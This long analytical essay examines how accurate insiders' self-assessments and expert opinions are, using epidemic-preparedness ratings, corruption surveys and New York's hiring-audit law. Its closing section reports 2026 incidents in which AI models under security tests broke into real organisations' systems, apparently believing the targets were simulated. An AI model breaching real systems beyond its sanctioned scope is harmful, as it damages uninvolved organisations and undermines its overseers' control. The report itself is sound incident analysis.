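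Much of this pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight. Suppose every participant guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overrate themselves by 48 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underrate themselves by 28. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, argue that this kind of regression to the mean produces nearly all of the effect. Using the same test to sort people and to check their estimates exaggerates the effect, because some people land in the bottom group only because they were unlucky that day.

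Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answers that the effect shrinks but survives when researchers sort people by a separate measure, such as earlier grades. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, also found the effect in British data that combined 18 ability tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16. The dispute over the cause is narrower, and both sides cite an online study by Jansen and colleagues in which a model that gave weak performers less insight fitted the data best. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that it fitted only slightly better, and that the difference was not visible when the results were plotted by quarters of ability.

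Neither side disputes that people's self-ratings track their performance loosely, or that weak performers overrate themselves on average. If agencies behave like individuals, which these studies did not test, their self-ratings will bunch together. An agency that finds 10% of violations might rate itself five out of ten, and one that finds 70% might rate itself six.

The wording of the question also matters. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes students who recognised that they lacked expertise when rating their general knowledge of politics. Regulators who admit to limited AI expertise in a survey may be showing the same modesty. They could be less accurate when asked something more specific, such as how well their last audit went. Dunning cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, of whom 36 failed the assessment.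 Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of themselves, and only 17 did afterwards.

Both sides accept that people can be overconfident when they apply a wrong rule they believe is right. In Dunning's example, people who ignore compound interest are quite sure that £100 invested at 5% a year will grow to £200 in 20 years, when the answer is £265. Some AI regulators may rely on such a rule. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws borrow product regulation's assumption that development ends before use begins. An official who believes this could be confident that one check before release is enough for a system that keeps changing.

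### Why agreement can mislead

Forty insiders who give similar answers may provide little more evidence than one, even though they seem much more convincing. This follows from the formula given earlier for the effective number of independent witnesses, which comes from comparing two averages. With *n* and ρ as before, let σ² be the variance (the average squared size) of each witness's error.

1. The variance of the sum of all the errors is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². The first term comes from the witnesses' separate errors and the second from what each pair has in common.
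2. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*². The result is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.
3. The average of *m* independent witnesses would have variance σ² / *m*.
4. The two averages are equally precise when *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, 40 interviewees are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones (*m* = 40 / 12.7). As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such interviewees is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent ones.

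| Witnesses | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the last 30 of the 40 interviews together add less than half the information that one independent witness would. Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

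The interviewer can't see this problem in the answers, because the shared part of the error moves them all in the same direction and doesn't spread them out. Suppose each witness is typically off by 20 percentage points, again with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. A researcher who judged precision from the spread of 40 answers would expect their average to be off by about 2.6 points, but it is typically off by about 11.

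Insiders attend the same briefings and conferences and read the same reports, so a regulator who has seen the Cambridge survey's figures on limited expertise may repeat them as a general impression in the next interview. Many insiders also have similar job histories, so they tend to overlook the same things. Someone who hears a claim from three colleagues may become surer of it, even if all three read it in the same report.

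No study appears to have measured the correlation among AI insiders, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The real correlation is probably higher among colleagues at one agency than among regulators on different continents. The choice of interviewees can therefore matter more than their number. If the 40 interviews covered two groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, they would be worth about six independent witnesses instead of three.

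## Self-assessments and expert opinion checked against outside measurement

The size and direction of insiders' errors are easier to study in older fields of government than in AI. Almost every government rates its own readiness for epidemics each year, and since 2016 teams of foreign experts have also rated many of them. Researchers have also compared experts' opinions about corruption with what residents and companies report from experience.

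### Governments rating their readiness for epidemics

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to maintain the means to detect and contain outbreaks, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Each state reports its progress to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year. Until 2017, states reported through a 256-item questionnaire, and a state's score in each area was the percentage of requirements it said it had met.

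For years nobody systematically checked countries' answers to the questionnaire. In March 2015, when Ebola threatened to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, WHO sent teams to check whether other countries could handle an imported case. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) gives the results for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Of the countries assessed there, 84% had reported having emergency plans for places such as airports and border crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. All of them had reported having a committee to coordinate the ministries involved, but the teams found one in only 25%. Differing standards cannot easily explain gaps this large, because a committee either exists or does not. However, the teams used a checklist written for Ebola, so they may have looked for something more specific than the questionnaire asked about.

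WHO introduced regular external evaluations in February 2016. A country volunteers, rates itself in 19 areas and sends the ratings to a team of about 8 to 12 foreign experts. The team spends roughly a week in the country, goes through the ratings with officials and visits sites. The two sides then agree on scores from 1 to 5.

Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, found that external scores were 1 to 1.5 points lower than self-ratings in 32 countries that had completed both in the same year. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, reported a gap of the same size in a larger set, with self-ratings from 127 countries in 2016 and 163 in 2017, and external scores from 74. They divided the self-rated percentages by 20 to put them on a five-point scale, so the 75% self-rating for preparedness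 became 3.75, against an external score of 2.2.

| Area | Self-rating, 2016 | Divided by 20 | External score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 85.07% | 4.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Preparedness | 75% | 3.75 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| Surveillance | 87.72% | 4.39 | 3.31 | 1.08 |
| Chemical hazards | 60.53% | 3.03 | 2.23 | 0.80 |
| Human resources | 63.36% | 3.17 | 2.9 | 0.27 |

The gap averages about 1.2 points across all 13 areas. Human resources was the only area with no statistically significant gap in either year. Tsai and Turbat suggest that this area is easy to judge, since every country has health workers and a programme for training them. Ministries also gave themselves one of their lowest ratings here, so officials and visitors both saw a shortage.

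Dividing by 20 distorts these figures because the percentages start at 0 and the external scale starts at 1. A country with nothing in place would give itself 0 and get 1 from the visitors, so it would seem to have underrated itself by a full point. Multiplying the share by four and adding one matches the scales at both ends. Preparedness then becomes 4.0, and its gap grows to 1.8. The gap in human resources grows from 0.27 to 0.63, which is still the smallest of the 13 but no longer close to zero.

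The sets of countries also differ. Few rich countries had volunteered for an external evaluation, according to *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021). Comparing the average self-rating of 127 countries with the average external rating of 74 volunteers could therefore make self-ratings look inflated simply because the volunteers were poorer.

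WHO staff have since removed most of this problem. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used only the 108 cases, from 93 countries, in which a country completed both assessments in the same year. In 2016 and 2017 the self-ratings were 20 points higher than the external teams' ratings on a 100-point scale, or one point out of five. So the countries did overrate themselves by the external teams' standards, but by slightly less than the first comparisons suggested.

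### Whether the governments were lying

Tsai and Turbat examined whether dishonesty explained the gap. They expected smaller gaps in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and citizens can contradict inflated scores. Instead, these countries were more common in the group with above-average gaps. When Tsai and Turbat considered civil liberties and human development (a United Nations measure of income, health and education) together, only human development was associated with above-average gaps. More developed countries had about three times the odds of an above-average gap.

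They attribute the gap to rich countries having many experts of their own, who understood the new standards differently from the visitors. In poor countries, both sides could see that little was in place. If so, much of the gap reflects disagreement about what counts as adequate.

This pattern is evidence against simple dishonesty, but the mismatched scales alone could have produced it. Suppose every country overrates itself by 20 percentage points. A country with 10% of the requirements in place reports 30%, which converts to 1.5, and the visitors give it 1.4. A country with 60% in place reports 80%, which converts to 4.0, and the visitors give it 3.4. Both countries exaggerate by the same amount, but the gap is 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

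Bishowkarma and colleagues, covering the years up to 2023, did not find that the gap grew with income. It was 11 points in high-income countries, 11.5 in low-income countries and 17 in lower-middle-income countries, with wide margins of error. Neither study supports the idea that poor or unfree governments do most of the exaggerating. However, Tsai and Turbat mention countries with few civil liberties and low development that repeatedly gave themselves 100% on more than 80% of the items.

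### Why the ratings came closer together

Between 2016 and 2017, as the external evaluations spread, self-ratings fell in all 13 areas, from an average of about 77% to 72%. Tsai and Turbat suggest that officials may have learned from the evaluations what the standards meant, or may have rated themselves more cautiously because they expected experts to visit. They also suggest that some countries may have lost funding and become less prepared.

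In 2018 WHO replaced the questionnaire with a shorter form, on which countries choose the best fit from five described levels for each of 24 indicators. Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, compared 2017 with 2018. In 2017 the average self-rating was 75% and the average external score was 56%, with a correlation of 0.59 between them. In 2018 the averages were 53.2% and 52.6%, and the correlation was 0.87.

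Health systems do not lose a quarter of their capacity in a year, so most of the fall in self-ratings must come from changes in how countries measured themselves or in which countries were compared. Kandel and colleagues, who work at WHO, attribute the fall to the clearer descriptions and the single choice per indicator. They add that, through the external evaluations, ministries had learned to agree on answers with one another and had gained better information.

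The improvement was real but smaller than these figures suggest. With more data, Bishowkarma and colleagues found that self-ratings still exceeded external ratings by 8 points in 2018–2020 and by 6 points in 2022–2023. In the last period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no significant difference, but the comparison used only 22 pairs of assessments, too few to detect small gaps reliably.

These pairs may also overstate how accurate self-ratings are in years without a visit, because they all come from years in which a country both filled in the form and received a foreign team. Officials could have copied the agreed scores onto the form, or reused their answers on the form when preparing for the visit.

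A ministry could also honestly score itself higher than external evaluators would, because some self-assessment questions are easier. Razavi and colleagues found that 23 of the 24 self-assessment indicators had a counterpart in the external evaluation. Thirteen matched directly, and for the other ten the external evaluation asked for more detail. For example, one self-assessment indicator on communicating risks in an emergency corresponds to five external ones. The study compared only the questions, so it does not show that countries answered them accurately.

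The two kinds of rating agreed most when both were low or both were high, and least when they fell between 40 and 80 out of 100. This is partly because scores near the end of a scale have less room to differ. Still, when a government rated itself weak, the foreign experts usually agreed.

### The external evaluators are judges too

External scores are also opinions. Bishowkarma and colleagues write that no gold standard exists for measuring these capacities, and that an external score depends on who is on the team. External evaluators tend to ask whether something works, while officials may think it enough that it exists. The evaluation also starts from the country's own ratings and ends in an agreed score, which probably moves the evaluators' scores closer to the country's. If so, the measured gap between the two is smaller than an independent team would find.

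Deaths seem to offer a check that doesn't depend on opinion. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared the external scores of 91 countries with their deaths from communicable diseases in 2019 and from COVID-19. Countries with higher scores had fewer communicable disease deaths, after allowing for differences such as wealth, age and access to care. They did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths, and three months into the pandemic they had more. Jain and colleagues conclude that the evaluation may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than a pandemic of a new one.

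Countries' self-ratings have a mixed record of predicting how they fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Learning from COVID-19* (Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies and found that higher self-ratings generally went with fewer cases and deaths, although some countries with high ratings had many deaths. *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19 ...* (Satria and Tsai, 2025) scored 80 countries for 2021 on how far they had reopened, how severe their epidemic was, and their quality of life. Countries with higher self-ratings did better on all three, but after controlling for civil liberties and government effectiveness, only the link with quality of life remained.

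They conclude that the self-assessment form leaves out the social side of a crisis, and propose adding an indicator on whether governments discuss priorities with the public beforehand. The finding may have a simpler explanation, which is that prosperous, peaceful countries rate themselves highly. The study's measure of quality of life combines happiness, peace, economic growth and human development, and most of these change slowly and were in place long before 2021.

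Reported COVID-19 deaths are also a worse measure than they appear, because a country needs capacity to count them. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided the deaths that countries reported by modelled estimates of all COVID-19 deaths. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75% of their deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. At those rates, if a high-income country and a sub-Saharan African country each lost 100 people per 100,000, they would report 75 and 9 deaths per 100,000, and the country that counted more completely would look about eight times worse.

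After correcting for under-reported deaths and the age of each population, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with a 10% higher score on the Global Health Security Index, an expert rating of preparedness, had about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days of COVID-19. These figures depend on the model used to make the corrections, and one co-author works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

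The date of the check also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the UK, higher-scoring countries had more COVID-19 deaths per person early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). A researcher who stopped in mid-2020 would have concluded that the experts had the ranking backwards. By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 the higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths (−0.55).

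Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that a failed prediction would not discredit the scores. A good response requires laboratories and emergency plans, but also leaders who use them and a public that trusts the government's advice. The scores are meant to find missing capacity, whereas deaths depend on how well a country responds. Their argument is sound, but it makes the scores hard to refute, because a defender can always blame a bad outcome on leadership. WHO's framework therefore also includes simulation exercises, which test whether the capacity works.

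### What experts believe about corruption

Experts who rate another country's government have no budget or reputation of their own at stake, but they may also know less about it. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2010), in *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable?*, tested how much less such experts knew in eight African countries. An earlier French version, *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* (2006), gives the method and the results for each country.

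Between 2001 and 2003, national statistics offices interviewed more than 35,000 adults in the main city of each country and asked, among other things, whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud then gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to about 350 researchers, development workers, senior officials and politicians. Each expert chose one of the countries and estimated what percentage of residents had answered yes to the corruption question.

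| Country | Residents who reported corruption | Experts' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |
| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |

On average, 13% of residents reported corruption, while the experts estimated 52%. The experts were right that petty corruption was common, since 13% a year is far above the level in rich countries, but 94% of them overestimated the rate.

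The experts also ranked the countries badly. The correlation between their estimates and residents' reports is −0.13, so their guesses were no help in telling which cities had more corruption. They gave Burkina Faso, which had a reputation for honesty, the lowest estimate, although its residents reported more corruption than those of five other countries. They gave Togo the highest estimate, but its residents reported less corruption than average. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suspect that Togo's authoritarian government influenced the experts' view of its clerks and police officers.

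Specialist knowledge did little to make the guesses more accurate. Experts on governance guessed about 6 points lower than others, which brought them slightly closer to the truth. Those who said they knew the country well guessed 6 or 7 points higher, perhaps because they had heard more local talk about corruption. People with both kinds of knowledge did no better than people with neither. Guesses also differed by political view, with experts who thought the country had too many civil servants overestimating corruption by about 7 points more than those who did not.

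Residents might have hidden their experiences out of fear, which would make the experts seem less accurate than they were. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud checked this in Togo, where people had the most to fear. Fewer than 10% of residents of Togo's capital said democracy worked well in the country, against an average of 61% across the eight countries, so they were evidently willing to criticise the government to an interviewer.

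Other surveys give different levels. A 2005 survey for the campaign group Transparency International found that 24% of people in the African countries it covered had experienced corruption. That is nearly twice 13%, but less than half of what the experts guessed.

The study covers only bribes that ordinary residents paid, and experts might be better at judging the theft of public funds or the sale of contracts. It also includes only eight countries, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.8 to 0.6. The experts' ranking might therefore have some value that the study could not detect.

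The overestimate of the level is better supported, though it may reflect how people guess more than their views of Africa. Seven of the eight average estimates lie between 49% and 59%. People with little idea of a percentage often guess near the middle, and 350 such people would produce a table much like this one.

### Evidence that expert ratings track experience

Other comparisons favour the experts. *What Can Firm and Household Surveys Tell Us About Expert Assessments of Corruption?*, a 2009 conference memo by Gehlbach, compares two expert ratings of corruption with a survey of companies in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The survey asked managers what share of annual sales firms like theirs typically paid in bribes. Countries where managers reported larger bribes generally got worse ratings. Gehlbach cites work by Stephen Knack and Daniel Treisman that found similar agreement between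 expert ratings and several other surveys.

These results need not conflict with the African ones. The countries in the company survey ranged from Slovenia and Estonia to Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan, which differ so much that an expert can tell them apart without knowing how much anyone pays. In the eight African cities, the share of people affected ranged only from 8% to 17%. Gehlbach's experts also only had to get the order right, while Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's had to give a number.

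The survey answers may also partly reflect a country's reputation, because managers who answer for "firms like yours" can draw on what they have read about their country, including expert ratings. Gehlbach also warns against trusting changes in a rating over time. Knack had found a large shift in one rating and suggested that its makers might have adjusted it to match Transparency International's index. If so, a country's score could change even though nothing in the country had.

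National ratings also hide large differences within countries. Kickbacks on government contracts varied about as much between Russian regions as between countries. In a survey of 29 countries, answers about bribes varied three to five times as much between neighbourhoods as between countries.

### The dispute over the Worldwide Governance Indicators

Combining several expert ratings that agree may cancel out their errors. The best-known attempt is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and colleagues began in the 1990s. By the mid-2000s the indicators drew on 37 sources from 31 organisations and scored 209 countries on six subjects, including government effectiveness and control of corruption. The method gives more weight to sources that agree with the rest and assumes that the sources' errors are independent.

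Critics, including Knack, challenged the assumption that raters' errors are independent. Raters read the same news and one another's reports, so their errors may be correlated. If they are, the method favors raters who agree with one another, and the scores' margins of error are too narrow. At an error correlation of 0.3, ten sources for a country would provide less evidence than three independent ones.

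Kaufmann, Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi replied in 2007 that sources may also agree because they are all accurate. They argued that if experts shared errors, expert ratings would agree more closely with one another than with surveys of companies, and they found little sign of this.

Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank made a different objection the same year, arguing that raters show a kind of halo effect: they see a growing economy and infer that its government must be competent. Kaufmann and colleagues answered that the evidence for this was weak, and their own earlier tests had suggested that a halo effect could not explain much of the pattern. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept that this may be true on average, but think it is wrong for particular countries and aspects of government.

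In 2010 Melissa Thomas questioned whether the Worldwide Governance Indicators measured governance at all, arguing that nobody had shown they were valid. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that a validity test is of little use for judging measures of governance, and that Thomas had produced no evidence that the indicators would fail one.

The African survey supports the first objection. The experts' guesses agreed fairly well with the World Bank's corruption scores (a correlation of −0.67, negative because a higher World Bank score means less corruption), but neither matched the residents' answers, which is the pattern shared error would produce. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud point out that this does not refute the World Bank's indicator, because the indicator also covers high-level corruption. Experts could share a correct view of corruption among ministers even if they are wrong about corruption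 among clerks.

Neither side can decisively test the second and third objections, because nobody has an independent measure of "government effectiveness" to compare with the score. Satria and Tsai's study of COVID-19 shows how easy this is to overlook. They used the same score to represent the quality of government when they tested whether health ministries' self-ratings were accurate, so they were partly checking one set of opinions against another.

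### Ratings of bank supervisors

In banking, researchers can compare ratings of a regulator with results in the industry it regulates. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank rate national bank supervisors against the Basel Core Principles, an international standard covering areas such as licensing, inspection and enforcement powers.

In a 2011 article, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared these ratings with the riskiness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They reported that neither the overall rating nor any of its components was robustly linked to how close banks were to insolvency. Their earlier study with Thierry Tressel, which used credit-rating agencies' grades to measure banks' soundness, had found one link. Banks were sounder where supervisors scored well on making them report regular and accurate financial data.

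Examiners who rate individual banks have a better record. Gaul and Jones found that their ratings predicted later performance. The difference fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable judgement, because an assessor who visits a national supervisor every few years must judge a whole institution and seldom learns whether the judgement was right. Bank failures are also rare and have many causes, so even useful ratings of supervisors might show no link with them.

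### How this applies to AI regulators

Health ministries' ratings of themselves came close to those of visiting evaluators only after WHO had described what each level meant and countries could expect a visit. AI regulators have few such descriptions and little prospect of a visit. If they rated their own readiness from 1 to 5, their accuracy would probably be more like that of the health ministries in 2016, when the error was about 20 points out of 100, than in 2023, when it was about 6.

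The direction of the error is less certain to carry over to AI regulators. Health ministries were reporting on a legal duty, which gave them a reason to look compliant, as an agency has at an accountability hearing. An AI regulator bidding for money has a reason to understate its capacity, so it would be a mistake to mark down its self-assessment by 20 points because health ministries overrated themselves.

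The human resources result is relevant to the most common complaint in the Cambridge survey, which was limited expertise or resources. Health ministries rated their staffing nearly as low as visitors did. Bishowkarma and colleagues also found no significant gap on staffing in the early years, although most other indicators showed one then. Officials know who is on their payroll, so AI regulators' reports of staff shortages probably deserve more trust than their general assurances of readiness.

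An official who estimates what share of AI violations go undetected is more like the corruption experts. The residents of the eight cities could correct those experts because people know when they have paid a bribe. Victims of biased software often don't know that it harmed them, so researchers could not get the missing figure for AI by surveying the public and would have to test the systems.

Counting AI incidents would raise the same difficulty as counting COVID-19 deaths. A regulator that looks harder will record more incidents, so a comparison that ignores this will make the better regulator appear to be failing.

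Experts may still be useful for ranking AI regulators that differ greatly. An expert who cannot say whether an agency finds 10% or 40% of violations may well be right that it does better than an agency with no technical staff. The African results suggest that expert rankings of agencies of similar strength could be of very little use, even when the experts agree closely.

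## AI rules and incidents where claims can be checked against records

The bribery surveys in Africa gave researchers a figure to compare with the experts' guesses. Nothing as good exists for AI oversight, but a few records allow a partial check. The longest-running ones concern hiring software in New York City.

### What the agency told the City Council

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

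In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), given to a City Council committee on 26 June 2025, Mayuga said that the department she heads was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources. She also said that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" by educating businesses first.

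A commissioner is well placed to know whether the department lacks expertise and resources. But the remarks also suited the department, because the committee was considering a bill that would put the department on a task force studying AI's effects on city workers. Mayuga repeated the point about expertise when discussing the bill, and an agency that doesn't want more AI work has a reason to stress how little it knows about AI. The claim is probably true anyway, since this is a consumer protection agency that the council gave an unfamiliar subject.

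The "culture of compliance" is a claim about performance, and researchers had already counted how many employers were visibly complying.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 had posted audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

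Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers to check the students' findings, and two of the 26 that replied supplied audits the students had missed. If the students missed audits at the same rate among employers that did not reply, the share with an audit would be about 12% instead of 5%. The 12% estimate is probably too high, because an employer with an audit to show has more reason to reply.

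For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. A team of six spent hundreds of hours on the search and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They also cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants.

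Together, the two percentages do not prove that nearly every large company is breaking the law, because tracking software may only store applications and some large companies may not hire in New York City.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how much their recruiters rely on its score.

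Each employer decides for itself which description fits, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why a search might find nothing, and six of them could explain a missing audit.

| Why an applicant finds no audit | Has the employer broken the law? |
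|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its software | No, if it is right |
| It uses the software but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the software |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software |
| It commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it | Yes, if it still uses the software |
| It posted the audit somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

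All six look the same from outside. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Fourteen employers in the city had posted audits, which fits equally well with a compliance rate of 100% if the law covered only those 14, 28% if it covered 50 of the 267, or 5% if it covered all 267.

There is some evidence of violations. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. These employers had a motive, because an unfavourable audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. Such a case can cost more than the city's fines, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. The auditors are insiders too, and their remarks don't show how often this happens.

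Missing repeat audits are stronger evidence of noncompliance than missing first audits, because most employers that published an audit in 2023 had accepted that the law covered them. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of them. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the software, and an employer that completed its first audit late in 2023 may not yet have needed another.

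### What few complaints and favourable audits can tell

Mayuga mentioned the small number of complaints just before she referred to the culture of compliance. According to *Null Compliance*, enforcement depends on complaints because the law doesn't let the department start investigations itself. But rejected applicants seldom know whether the law covers the software that scored them. Students who had an hour of training often couldn't find the required documents in half an hour. The department would therefore receive few complaints whether violations were rare or common.

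Published audits give little evidence of whether the software is fair. An audit reports an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate is 0.4 and the men's is 0.5, so the ratio of the two is 0.8. Another 20 applicants do not state their sex. If all 20 are women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate is 40 out of 120 and the ratio is 0.67. If all 20 are women whom it advanced, the rate is 60 out of 120 and the ratio is 1.

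Such gaps are common, as 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if those applicants resembled the rest. A good deal of biased software could therefore go unnoticed even in a city where every employer complied.

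The counts are consistent with Mayuga's testimony about capacity. An agency with expertise and investigators would presumably not leave outsiders to find audits one website at a time, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. On performance, the counts neither support nor refute the claim of a culture of compliance. Settling that would require seeing how employers use their software.

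### Inventories that agencies compile themselves

Government agencies make similar decisions about scope when they list their own AI tools. New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's AI governance in 2023 and a follow-up in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report what they used.

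The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. This does not contradict the comptroller. If agencies listed 60 of their 100 tools one year and 90 of 300 the next, the list would be longer, but its completeness would have fallen from 60% to 30%.

Agencies are far more likely to leave a tool off a self-reported inventory than to invent one, so the inventory is best read as a minimum. An agency may omit a tool because it does not regard the tool as AI or thinks the rules don't apply. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes a case from DiNapoli's separate audit of state agencies, in which the Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from oversight under the state's AI policy, contrary to a determination by the state's IT office. The auditors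 examined only four agencies in detail, so this one disputed exemption doesn't show how common the problem is. The state also had no inventory to check.

These audits cover governments' own use of AI, not their oversight of companies. They are still a useful test of what insiders know, because an agency needs no new legal power to find out what software its staff use. If its list is incomplete, the cause must be something else, either unclear definitions or nobody having the job of checking. The audits found gaps in the city's list but did not determine how many tools are missing.

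In 2025 the New York City Council passed legislation to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that would not depend only on agencies' own accounts. The office would analyse agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. It was due by June 2026. As of that summer, City Hall had announced only that it had budgeted six positions for the office.

### Break-ins during security tests

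The security incidents of 2026 provide a different kind of check because they have dates. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. All these tests came from one contractor, Irregular, which runs security evaluations for AI developers. The test environments had internet access they should not have had.

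Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its test records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

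Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August among test runs the search had left out, while they were assembling records for METR, which Anthropic had asked to review the incidents. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Preparing for an outside review may have made the company's own account more accurate, as with the health ministries that rated themselves more cautiously once foreign experts began to visit.

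Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models' written reasoning treated their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

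Meta disclosed one incident in early August. In a statement quoted in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026), the company blamed a misconfiguration during Irregular's testing and promised a report once it had finished investigating.

Google took the longest to disclose its incidents publicly. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three May incidents on 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal's story about them appeared. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

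| Developer | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Time unnoticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to 3–4 months | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | 6–8 months | 9 September |
| Meta, one incident | May, by one press account | Unclear; Irregular told developers in late July | About 2–3 months | Early August |
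| Google, three incidents | May | Apparently Irregular, which told Google in late July | About 2–3 months | 18 September |

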